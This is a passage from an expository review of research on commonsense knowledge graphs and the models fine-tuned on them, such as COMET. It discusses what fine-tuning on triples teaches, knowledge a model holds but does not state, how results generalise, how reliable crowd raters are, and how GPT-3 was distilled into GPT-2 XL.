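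The pretrained model scored higher than the one without pretraining on all nine ATOMIC relations. The gain was 5 to 12 points on the six relations about X, the person who acts in the event, but only 2 to 4 on the three about other people, where even the pretrained model was usually wrong.

One example shows more clearly what pretraining contributed. The training data contained only one ConceptNet triple about mangoes, that people use them for salsa. The pretrained model completed (mango, IsA, ...) with "fruit", while the copy without pretraining wrote "spice", a reasonable guess from the salsa triple alone.

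Bosselut and colleagues also trained the pretrained model on smaller parts of ATOMIC. They didn't have people rate the results, so the table gives perplexity and BLEU-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among when it predicts the crowdworkers' tails, so lower is better. BLEU-2 measures word overlap, and higher is better.

| Training triples | Pretrained | Perplexity | BLEU-2 |
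|---|---|---|---|
| about 7,100 (1%) | yes | 23.8 | 5.1 |
| about 71,000 (10%) | yes | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| about 355,000 (50%) | yes | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| about 710,000 (all) | yes | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| about 710,000 (all) | no | 15.2 | 13.2 |

By these measures, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 10% of the triples did about as well as a model trained on all of them without pretraining. Doubling the data from 50% to 100% of the triples hardly helped.

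The poor result with 1% of the triples doesn't show that GPT lacked the knowledge. Da and colleagues' model did well with a hundredth as many triples, but it was T5-11B, which is far larger than the original GPT. On ATOMIC, GPT also had to learn each relation as a new symbol. The scores also depend on matching a crowdworker's choice of words, which takes more than 69 examples to pick up.

The score of a model trained on the triples without pretraining also does not show that a pretrained model gets the same share of its knowledge from them. Both the web text and the triples can teach a model that people feel happy after moving house. When both sources can teach the same fact, training without one can show only that the other is enough to teach it.

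### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

The experiments so far don't separate triples a model already encodes from triples that are new to it. Researchers have done this for encyclopedic facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took questions derived from Wikidata triples and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one with ten different sets of four examples in the prompt. Each time they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples. Their method, SliCK, sorts the facts into four groups:

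- Highly known (24% of facts): the most probable answer is always right.
- Maybe known (23%): it is sometimes right.
- Weakly known (17%): it is never right, but a sample sometimes is.
- Unknown (36%): no answer is ever right.

They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. When its accuracy on other questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it could answer most of the known training questions but only a few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned those too, and its answers to other questions got worse. A simple equation describes the pattern well:

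$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer. If half of the examples are known and half unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both. The test questions covered different facts from the training examples, so the model now got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

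Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, reached a similar conclusion about training models to follow instructions. Trying to teach models additional world knowledge this way often did not help and sometimes made them markedly worse. Success depended on keeping the model's knowledge consistent before and after training.

If everyday facts behave the same way, 50 updates on 69 triples taught T5-11B almost no new facts. Even the fully trained GPT-2 XL was trained on each triple only once, and the original COMET on each fewer than five times, so they probably memorised few individual unfamiliar triples. The models and training settings differ, so this is only a rough guide. But everyday facts are more connected than Wikidata's. A triple about what people need before adopting a cat also helps with dogs, whereas the location of one town doesn't help a model predict the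 location of another. A model could learn such a pattern from thousands of triples in a single pass, and it would count as new knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning teaches more than a format. Training only on highly known facts gave 60.1% accuracy on held-out "maybe known" facts, while training on "maybe known" facts gave 69.9%, with no loss on highly known ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to under 5% after training only on highly known ones. The choice of training examples therefore affects which known facts a model will state. Fine-tuning on a set of very obvious triples might make a model worse at stating less obvious ones.

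Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown encyclopedic facts, allowing only some of its parameters to change. Da and colleagues' measurements did not include this kind of test.

| Parameters that could change | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in the training data | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
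| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the right form but learned almost none of the new facts. Training attention alone can therefore teach a model an interface without teaching it facts, which fits Da and colleagues' account.

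The separation is less clean in larger models. When all of the attention parameters were trained in versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the model learned enough new facts to damage old ones. To prevent this, Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one attention table per layer. So attention can hold new facts in models about the size of T5-11B, and the second row shows that feed-forward layers can also learn the form of the answer. Knowing which kind of layer changed most therefore isn't enough to tell what the model learned.

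The damage to old facts depends on how closely the new ones resemble them. When Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of a million invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the places had random codes for names, it fell by at most 4. They explain this by treating the network as one shared memory. Learning that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a_j$ changes the score of an answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

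$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the vectors that represent the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_{a_j}$ are the output vectors of the two answers, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. If the subjects have similar vectors, the last factor is large, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

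Commonsense triples consist almost entirely of familiar words, so by this account false or unusual ones could do a lot of damage. For the same reason, what the model learns from a true triple about cats might usefully carry over to dogs. Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented the damage by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training. The drop on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

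### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

The interface explanation assumes that models hold many facts they don't state. *Inside-Out* tested this with about 1,700 encyclopedic questions and three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It defines how well a model knows the answer to a question $q$ as the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

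$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\,]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$. One scoring method is the probability that the model would write the answer. Another is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to estimate whether the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the classifier gives a higher $K$ than every method based on the model's output.

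One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of them, while the classifier, which uses the model's internal states, did so in all eight. Across the whole test, the classifier scored 40% higher on average than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models differ a great deal in how much of their knowledge is missing from their outputs.

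The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it might have supplied some of the knowledge. To guard against this, the researchers trained it on other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, but it could still have learned general signs of a plausible answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal vectors predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model's vectors do. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own vectors had an advantage of only about 5%, so much of what such classifiers detect may not be specific to the model. However, the advantage was statistically significant, and predicting correctness is a different task from ranking answers.

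Letting a model reason before it answers provides evidence that it holds facts it doesn't state directly, without using a classifier or changing the model's parameters. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning brings out answers a model would otherwise almost never give, even to simple factual questions that need no step-by-step logic. Calderon and colleagues compared facts that a model encoded but couldn't state directly with facts that it didn't seem to encode. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the first group and at most about 20% of the second. If reasoning mainly helped models guess, the two groups should have improved by similar amounts.

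Training can improve a model's access to facts it already stores. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, models don't reason their way to these facts as well as they could, and that rewarding them for correct answers teaches them to do it better. Da and colleagues propose a similar explanation for fine-tuning on triples. These studies make that explanation more believable, but they all concern encyclopedic facts, and none shows that fine-tuning on commonsense triples works by uncovering hidden knowledge.

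### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test this, one could fine-tune two copies of the same model on equally large sets of triples with the same mix of relations, but leave everything about one subject, such as animals, out of the second set. People would then rate both copies' answers to questions about animals. If fine-tuning only teaches the model to state what it already holds, the copy that saw no animal triples should do just as well, because it can learn what AtLocation means from triples about kitchen tools. If the triples supply the knowledge, that copy should do clearly worse. The pretrained COMET's answer that a mango is a fruit is a test of this kind, but with only one example.

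To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers could use a method like SliCK before fine-tuning to sort the animal facts by how reliably the model already states them. Human raters would need to judge the answers, because everyday questions have several right ones. Any benefit from the animal triples should be largest on facts the model never stated under any prompt. The researchers could also swap the generated tails between heads and have people rate the mismatched triples. If raters accepted many of them, vague answers would explain part of every acceptance rate in this literature, including the 75.7%.

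The experiment should cover models of several sizes and training sets from 69 triples to the whole graph. T5-11B might do equally well with or without the animal triples, while GPT-2 XL does much worse without them. In that case, the triples would teach the large model to state knowledge it already holds but add knowledge to the small one. This would also explain why 69 triples helped T5-11B so much and GPT-2 XL so little.

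## Where do the gains from fine-tuning on triples stop?

Results on a head-disjoint split show that a fine-tuned model can handle new heads, but not how well it handles a new graph or a question whose answer never appeared as a tail in training. In *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 XL on both and checked whether one model can learn several graphs at once.

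They used ConceptNet (about 80,000 training triples), ATOMIC (578,000) and TupleKB (99,000), a graph of science facts such as (salt, dissolve in, water) that software had extracted from text. For each graph, no head in the test set appeared in the training set. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried fine-tuning with a solved example in front of each question. The example was always the most similar training triple with the same relation, so (go to pub, UsedFor) came after (go to restaurant, UsedFor, eat out). They also tried adapter tuning, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small extra network inside each block.

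### Several graphs, and a new one

The table gives scores on METEOR, another measure of how closely a model's tails match the human-written ones, where 1 is the maximum.

| How GPT-2 XL was used | ConceptNet | TupleKB | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no example | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.142 |
| Untuned, one example in the prompt | 0.079 | 0.087 | 0.157 |
| Fine-tuned on this graph only | 0.178 | 0.215 | 0.291 |
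| Fine-tuned on all three graphs | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.284 |

Training on three knowledge graphs together neither lowered nor raised scores much. With every training method, the score on each graph stayed within 0.01 of the score from training on that graph alone. The graphs had few facts in common, since only 8.4% of ConceptNet's facts also appear in TupleKB.

In the transfer test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two graphs and then on the third, sometimes with as little as 1% of the third graph's triples. It did no better than a model fine-tuned only on the third graph. With adapter tuning it did worse, which they attribute to overfitting on the first two graphs.

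This suggests that what the model learned in fine-tuning was tied to each graph's own relations and phrasing. If fine-tuning taught a general ability to state everyday facts, a model that had already learned to complete ConceptNet and TupleKB triples should have needed fewer ATOMIC triples.

The test may have missed some transfer, though. One per cent of ATOMIC is about 5,800 triples, or more than 600 per relation, while Da and colleagues got good results from T5-11B with three per relation. Any benefit from training on other graphs might only be visible with far less data. METEOR scores also depend on matching a graph's particular style, which the model can't learn from other graphs. If the earlier training had made the model's statements truer without making them sound more like ATOMIC, the score would barely have changed.

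### New triples made from old tails

For the third test, Wang and colleagues removed every training triple whose tail also occurs in the test set, then put back none, 25%, 50% or all of them before training. They scored test questions separately by whether their tails appeared in the full training set.

With all the triples put back, every method did much better on questions with familiar tails. As Wang and colleagues removed the triples, scores on those questions fell, while scores on questions with unfamiliar tails hardly moved. Removing triples also shrinks the training set, but if a lack of data had caused the drop, both scores should have fallen. The model seems to rely heavily on having seen the answer attached to some other head.

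Word-overlap scores exaggerate this drop. If the listed answer is "tired", a model that hasn't seen that tail in training may write "ready to collapse", which is just as true but scores close to zero. Human ratings would show how much of the drop comes from false answers rather than different wording.

COMET's output has the same pattern. On the ConceptNet test, Bosselut and colleagues found that 59.25% of the generated triples were absent from the training data, but only 3.75% had a new tail. Of the 1,200 outputs, about 489 were copies of training triples, 666 were new combinations with a familiar tail, and 45 had a new tail. On ATOMIC, where every head was new, 9.7% of the generated tails were new. Counting each distinct tail once, just over half were new, so COMET produced many new phrases but used each one rarely and repeated familiar ones.

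Reusing tails limits a knowledge model mostly to adding new links between phrases the graph already contains. A reused tail can still be correct, as "fruit" is for both mangoes and pears. Crowdworkers also repeat tails.

Some of the new triples also nearly repeat training triples. COMET generated (doctor, CapableOf, save life), and the training data contained (doctor, CapableOf, save person life). To see how common this was, Bosselut and colleagues compared each new triple with the nearest training triple that had the same head and relation. They counted the words that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one tail into the other, ignoring words like "the", and divided by the length of the longer tail. The doctor example scores 1/3. More than 75% of the new triples scored at least 0.5, so most were not near-copies by this measure. But the measure counts every word replacement equally,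 however similar the meanings. For example, "walk on" and "stand on", as uses for a floor, would get the maximum score of 1 if the count ignores "on".

Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues had already found a more serious problem with the ConceptNet test set that Bosselut and colleagues used, in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?* (2018). Its triples have the highest confidence scores in ConceptNet, and those tend to be facts that contributors entered several times in slightly different words. The test set contains (egg, IsA, food), for example, and the training data contains (egg, IsA, type of food). For each test triple, people judged how close the best match was among the five nearest training triples. They did the same for a random sample of ConceptNet and for triples that software had extracted from Wikipedia. The columns don't add up to 100% because the researchers left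 out triples that were false or weren't common sense.

| Closest match in the training data | Standard test set | Random ConceptNet sample | Wikipedia triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, minor rewording | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| Different relation, minor rewording | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Same relation, related word | 4% | 16% | 17% |
| Different relation, related word | 4% | 3% | 8% |
| Nothing directly related | 2% | 29% | 44% |

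In the standard test, 87% of the triples only reworded something in the training data, which made weak methods look strong. On the full test, the best existing network for telling true triples from corrupted ones had an F1 of 89.2, and a simpler model by Jastrzębski and colleagues had 89.0. On the third of the test triples farthest from the training data, which mattered most, the network's score fell to 72.0 and the simpler model's only to 82.1.

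These were small networks that predate models like BERT, but the lesson also applied to later models. It helps explain why the systems trained on ConceptNet beat BERT-large on ConceptNet's own test but lost to it when Feldman and colleagues tested them on triples from Wikipedia. It is also why Wang and colleagues made a new split of ConceptNet before using it.

### What bad triples teach

The knowledge graph TransOMCS uses ConceptNet's relations, but software extracted its triples from web text, and many are poor. Raters accepted only 41.7% of them overall, and 15.9% of those about what things are made of.

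Hwang and colleagues removed the triples with low confidence scores, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rest and had people rate its output on new heads. Raters accepted 26.9% of its tails, down from 28.7% before fine-tuning. BART did worse, at 23.8%. On the other three graphs, the same procedure raised GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate by 24 to 36 points.

Fine-tuning on TransOMCS raised GPT-2 XL's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap, from 0.05 to 0.30. This was a larger gain than on ConceptNet, where the score rose from 0.06 to 0.19. But the model had learned to produce triples like those in TransOMCS, including the bad ones, so word overlap alone made the training look more successful than it was.

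Hwang and colleagues conclude that language models need accurate examples. That is plausible, but each model was tested on heads from the graph it had trained on, so the test heads changed along with the training triples. TransOMCS's heads may be harder to complete sensibly. The untuned GPT-2 XL scored 28.7% on them and 50.3% on ConceptNet's, and raters said they couldn't judge 17.8% of its TransOMCS output. Since both graphs use the same relations, one could train a model on TransOMCS and test it on ConceptNet's heads. If the acceptance rate stayed low, the quality of the triples would be the likely cause.

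### What the raters can measure

Raters rejected 6.5% of the human-written triples in ATOMIC 2020, and the rejection rate was much higher for some relations. They accepted only 75.4% of the triples about what things are made of, so a knowledge model trained on those is unlikely to reach 90% acceptance.

Some of those rejections must be mistakes by the raters. If each of the three people who judged a triple independently recognises a true one with probability $p$, the majority accepts it with probability

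$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.85$ this is about 0.94. Raters who each wrongly reject 15% of true triples would therefore together reject about 6% of a graph in which every triple was true, which is close to the actual rejection rate for ATOMIC 2020. Raters can also accept false triples, so ATOMIC 2020 may still contain some. An acceptance rate in the low nineties therefore can't show whether a graph is perfect or merely good.

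Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement $P_o$ with the rate $P_e$ that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For instance, two raters who each accept 70% of triples at random will agree 58% of the time, so at that acceptance rate a kappa of 0.46 corresponds to agreeing about 77% of the time. The two people who rated triples for Jastrzębski and colleagues had a kappa of 0.48, so this level of agreement isn't peculiar to one group of crowdworkers. Hwang and colleagues had even screened their crowdworkers by asking applicants to judge six hand-picked triples. Applicants had to get them all right or give a reasonable defence of a single wrong answer. Such a screen removes careless people, along with some who honestly disagree with the expected answers.

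*A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) measures how much people honestly differ about such claims. In the study, 2,046 people each rated 50 of 4,407 claims, giving their own opinion and predicting what most others would think. According to *Commonsensicality*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, CSSLab, people agreed most about plain factual claims about the physical world. Race and political leaning made little difference. When the researchers looked for groups of people who all accepted the same set of claims, they mostly found either small groups or groups that shared few claims. That last finding relies on predicted answers, because each person rated only about 1% of the claims and a model filled in the rest.

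Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, reused these ratings. They score a claim by combining how far people are from an even split with how well they predict the majority. If a share $d$ of raters agree with the claim and a share $a$ correctly predict the majority view, the score is

$$m = \sqrt{2\,|d - 0.5| \times a}.$$

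Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought that others would, which gives a score of 0.83. To test how stable such scores are, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves' scores, which had an average correlation of 0.60. About 23 people had rated each claim, so each half had about a dozen raters per claim. Scores from a dozen raters are therefore a rather unstable measure of how widely people share a claim, and scores from three would be less stable.

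This overstates the problem for knowledge graphs. Only 1,278 of the claims came from ConceptNet or ATOMIC. More came from aphorisms and political campaign emails, where disagreement is to be expected. For instance, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claims that raters classed as facts scored 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than those classed as opinions, but many ATOMIC triples are closer to opinions. For example, whether someone who votes for a friend does so "to give support" depends on what one thinks of people.

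Nguyen and colleagues also gave the claims to 35 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5, and scored each by how often it agreed with the human majority and correctly predicted the majority's view. Twenty-five of them did worse than the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus did better than about a third. The people had a slight advantage because their own votes counted toward the majority, but correcting for this gave similar results. Nobody scores 100%, so the median person is a more informative standard.

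Fine-tuned BART's 84.5% on ATOMIC 2020 is close to the point where a vote of three raters stops being useful. A later model that scored 90% might write tails that are true more often, or it might have learned to write safe tails that no rater objects to. Collecting more ratings per triple and reporting the share of raters who accept it would help distinguish these cases.

### From triples to reasoning tests

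Researchers have also tested whether training on triples makes models better at answering questions. In *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) combined several graphs, including ConceptNet and ATOMIC, and turned the triples into multiple-choice questions with the tail as the right answer. They trained models on these questions, then tested them on five existing benchmarks without using any of the benchmarks' own training questions. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters).

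| Test | Untuned | Trained on questions from triples | Trained on the test's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (written from ConceptNet) | 45.0% | 66.4% | 78.5% |
| SocialIQA (written from ATOMIC) | 47.3% | 63.6% | 76.6% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 67.6% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| aNLI (likely explanations of events) | 65.5% | 71.5% | 85.6% |
| WinoGrande (who or what a sentence refers to) | 57.5% | 60.0% | 79.3% |

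Fine-tuning on triples improved performance on every test, but most on the two based on the same knowledge graphs as the triples. On those two, it closed about 60% of the gap between the untuned model and the one trained on the test's own questions, compared with about 25% on the other three. Performance improved least on WinoGrande. In one of its questions, Robert doesn't regret punching Justin because one of them had suffered an injustice, and the model has to choose which. It needs more than facts about punches and regret to work that out.

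Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is most effective on tests with little overlap with the graphs. They mainly compare it with earlier methods and with a larger model, T5-3B, which averaged 74.7% on the three independent tests, compared with 68.0% for RoBERTa-large. Some of that lead may come from T5-3B's size rather than the triples. Training raised RoBERTa-large's score by 19 points on the tests derived from the graphs and by 4.5 points on the others.

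Adding more triples soon stopped helping. RoBERTa-large did best with 5% of the questions, and the T5 models levelled off at about a third. T5-3B gained around 7 points between 5% and 33%, so a larger model could use more triples before its gains levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of picking the most useful 5% of triples for T5-large, and none clearly beat picking at random, which gave an average accuracy of 62.0%. Training on questions about categories, such as what kind of thing a mango is, gave only 58.6%, which fits Hwang and colleagues' view that models already learn such facts from text. When the researchers chose the questions on which the model had been least confident in the listed answer during earlier training, the average fell to 32.9%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, accuracy was 7.7%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. A model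 has to learn something systematic to score that low. Many of the training questions probably had a wrong or inferior answer marked as correct, so the model learned to avoid the sensible option. Training on these questions made T5-large worse, whereas TransOMCS had merely failed to help GPT-2 XL.

### Learning the task or memorising the answers

When training improves a test score, the model may have learned how to approach the questions or memorised useful answers. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing three kinds of training on GPT-2 and BART. Fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Prefix-tuning keeps them fixed and trains extra vectors that feed into each attention layer. Autoprompt leaves the model unchanged and searches for a few words to add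 to the question. The researchers trained the models on the tests' own questions instead of triples, so their results are only indirect evidence about knowledge models.

ProtoQA tests whether models can give typical answers to questions like "Name a vegetable that people like to steam". Ma and colleagues trained on a subset whose answers had no words in common with the test answers. Fine-tuning then did far worse than with the full data, prefix-tuning lost less, and Autoprompt lost almost nothing. When they instead used a subset of similar size containing the training questions most like the test questions, fine-tuning did as well as with the full data. Fine-tuning had evidently gained a lot from seeing the test answers during training. For example, a model that learned "cauliflower" from the question about steaming could repeat it when asked for a vegetable as large as your head, and be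 right without knowing how large a cauliflower is.

In the second test, CommonGen, the model has to combine three to five given words into a sentence. It allows a cleaner comparison because two of its training subsets were the same size. On BLEU-4, which measures word overlap, here on a scale up to 100, fine-tuned BART scored slightly higher than prefix-tuned BART after training on a random subset that resembled the test (34.1 against 33.4), but slightly lower after training on a subset that avoided the test's words (31.5 against 32.8). Autoprompt, which leaves the model untouched, produced no meaningful sentences.

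Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether fine-tuning makes a model forget what it learned in pretraining, though they suggest it does. A fine-tuned model may do badly on unfamiliar answers because it has lost facts, or because it retains them but is now biased toward answers from its training data. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model on the same facts before and after training. Forgetting is a reasonable suspicion, since Gekhman and colleagues did this for encyclopedic facts and found real losses, and Gupta and colleagues' repair training turned more than half of a model's right answers wrong.

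Freezing a model's original parameters preserves what it learned in pretraining, but the newly added parameters can still learn to favour familiar tails. Wang and colleagues recommend prefix-tuning for knowledge models because it keeps the original parameters frozen. But their adapter tuning also froze them, and it depended on familiar tails as much as fine-tuning did.

### Does an inference fit the situation?

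In most evaluations of knowledge models, raters judge whether a tail is plausible for a short head. A useful inference also has to change when the situation does. In a small test of this, Ma and colleagues slightly reworded 30 ProtoQA questions so that they called for different answers. Raters judged 54.8% of the fine-tuned BART's answers correct on the original questions and 42.3% on the reworded ones. Nearly half of its answers (44.7%) were the same for both versions.

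Ma and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that the model retrieves memorised answers without reasoning. But Autoprompt, which can't memorise answers in the model's parameters, still repeated 38.1%. Most of the repetition therefore seems to come from BART's weak response to small changes in wording, which was present before fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the new questions may also have been harder, and agreement among their raters was only fair (kappa 0.36).

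COMET fails in a related way when a fact about one situation should carry over to a similar one. *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the online version trained on ATOMIC 2020. That graph includes the fact that someone who catches a cold has been around a sick person. COMET didn't produce this cause for "a contagious disease" or for chickenpox, which it attributed to chickens. It produced a typical consequence of skin diseases when prompted about them in general, but not when prompted about chickenpox.

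These are selected examples, so they don't show how often COMET makes this kind of error. A high acceptance rate doesn't rule the error out, because raters will accept "to see a doctor" for chickenpox, flu and a broken arm alike. More informative inferences depend on recognising what kind of thing the head describes.

He et al. argue that more triples of the same kind can't solve this. Fewer than 1% of the concepts in Probase, a large collection of categories drawn from web text, appear in the heads of ATOMIC 2020. The researchers propose adding triples about categories, such as (PersonX gets [disease], xWant, see a doctor), which a program can apply to any disease. People checked 81,000 such triples, and models trained on their judgements produced 2.9 million more from ATOMIC. He et al. report that the added triples improve COMET-style generation and question answering.

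Choosing the right category is difficult. We can infer from diseases in general that a person will see a doctor, but only some diseases imply a rash. The category that makes an inference valid can also depend on context that a triple leaves out. For example, a tomato is a vegetable in the kitchen and a fruit in a biology class.

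## Do larger models still need triples written by people?

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) came before He and colleagues used models to extend ATOMIC. It used GPT-3 to write an entire graph in the style of ATOMIC, then trained the much smaller GPT-2 XL on the better triples. Raters accepted more statements from this GPT-2 XL than from GPT-3, and also preferred it to a GPT-2 XL trained on triples written by people.

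### How GPT-3 wrote a knowledge graph

In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher, usually by matching the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Free text has too many possible answers for that, and OpenAI did not give users GPT-3's full probabilities. West and colleagues therefore trained the student on text that the teacher wrote. If $P_T$ is the teacher's distribution over statements and $P_S$ the student's, training reduces

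$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_T}\left[-\log P_S(y)\right],$$

which is small when the student gives high probability to the teacher's statements. This is the ordinary next-word loss with GPT-3's output as the training text. People can read and rate that text before the student trains on it.

The largest GPT-3 model first generated the heads of the triples, which are events. Each prompt listed ten events drawn at random from 100 that the researchers had picked from ATOMIC 2020, and the model continued the list. This produced 165,000 different events.

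For the tails, the researchers used seven relations, covering what a person intends, needs, wants, feels and does, how others would describe them, and what could prevent the event. They worded each prompt so that the sentence implied the relation. For xNeed, the prompt gave ten solved examples and then "For this to happen, X needed to ...", which the model had to complete. Generating about 12 million tails with the largest model would have cost too much, so they used the second-largest. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples, which cost about $6,000 in total. The researchers estimate that the 609,000 human-written triples with the same relations cost about $40,000, or 6 cents each, compared with a tenth of a cent for each generated triple.

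Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's triples and 86.8% of the human-written ones. To close that gap, the researchers had people judge 10,000 of GPT-3's triples, one person per triple, and used 8,000 of the judgements to train a critic, a version of RoBERTa that predicts whether a person would accept a triple. If $A(x)$ is 1 when the critic accepts triple $x$ and 0 when it doesn't, the student now learns from

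$$P_{T'}(x) \propto P_T(x)\,A(x).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "X cannot find his shirt" GPT-3 generates "X looks in the laundry" 50% of the time, "X is late for work" 30% and "X is wearing a shirt" 20%. If the critic rejects the last of these, the other two tails make up all of the training data, at 62.5% and 37.5%. But the critic can only remove statements, so if GPT-3 never generates a particular true statement, $P_T(x)$ is zero and the statement will be missing from the training data.

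| Triples | Number | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (ATOMIC 2020, same relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| Critic removes about 20% | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| Critic removes about a third | 4.4 million | 91.5% |
| Critic removes about half | 3.0 million | 95.3% |
| Critic removes about 60% | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

Even the smallest filtered set has four times as many triples as the human-written one. The critic could reject some triples from the event alone, because GPT-3 had written odd events such as "X has a fire in the bath", which make any triple they appear in a bad one. But a version of the critic given only the event had an average precision of 86.2, compared with 94.0 for one given the whole triple and 79.3 for random guessing. So the critic had also learned something about which tails fit which events.

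### How a student can beat its teacher

West and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 pairs of events and relations from ATOMIC 2020's test set.

| Model | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, untuned | 45.1% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on human-written triples | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on all of GPT-3's triples | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the 4.4 million | 82.9% |
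| GPT-2 XL, trained on the 2.5 million | 87.5% |

(GPT-2 XL scored only 72.5% after training on human-written triples in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, but that covered all 23 relations.)

It isn't surprising that the students trained on filtered triples beat GPT-3, since the critic had removed most of GPT-3's mistakes from those triples, using human judgements that GPT-3 wasn't trained on. GPT-3 was also tested without the critic, which might have rejected all its tails and left no answer. A stronger baseline would have been to generate ten tails with GPT-3 and use the critic to choose the best.

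The student trained on everything is harder to explain, because it learned from GPT-3's mistakes too and still scored 5 points higher. West and colleagues suggest that training filtered out some of the mistakes, and that it helps to specialise in one kind of statement. They didn't test either idea, but the filtering could work because GPT-3 picked each word partly at random, so it sometimes wrote a bad tail even where it favoured a good one. If it wrote one good tail 70% of the time and thirty different bad ones 1% of the time each, a student that learned exactly these proportions but always wrote its most probable tail would always write the good one. The student would still repeat the mistakes that GPT-3 made consistently.

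The size difference between the student and its teacher may also be smaller than it looks. West and colleagues describe the student as 100 times smaller, which is true if the teacher is the largest GPT-3 model. But the second-largest generated the tails, and the researchers say they tested GPT-3 with the same method, so they may have compared the student with that smaller model.

I would be more careful about the comparison with human-written triples if "better" means that GPT-3 writes better triples than people do.

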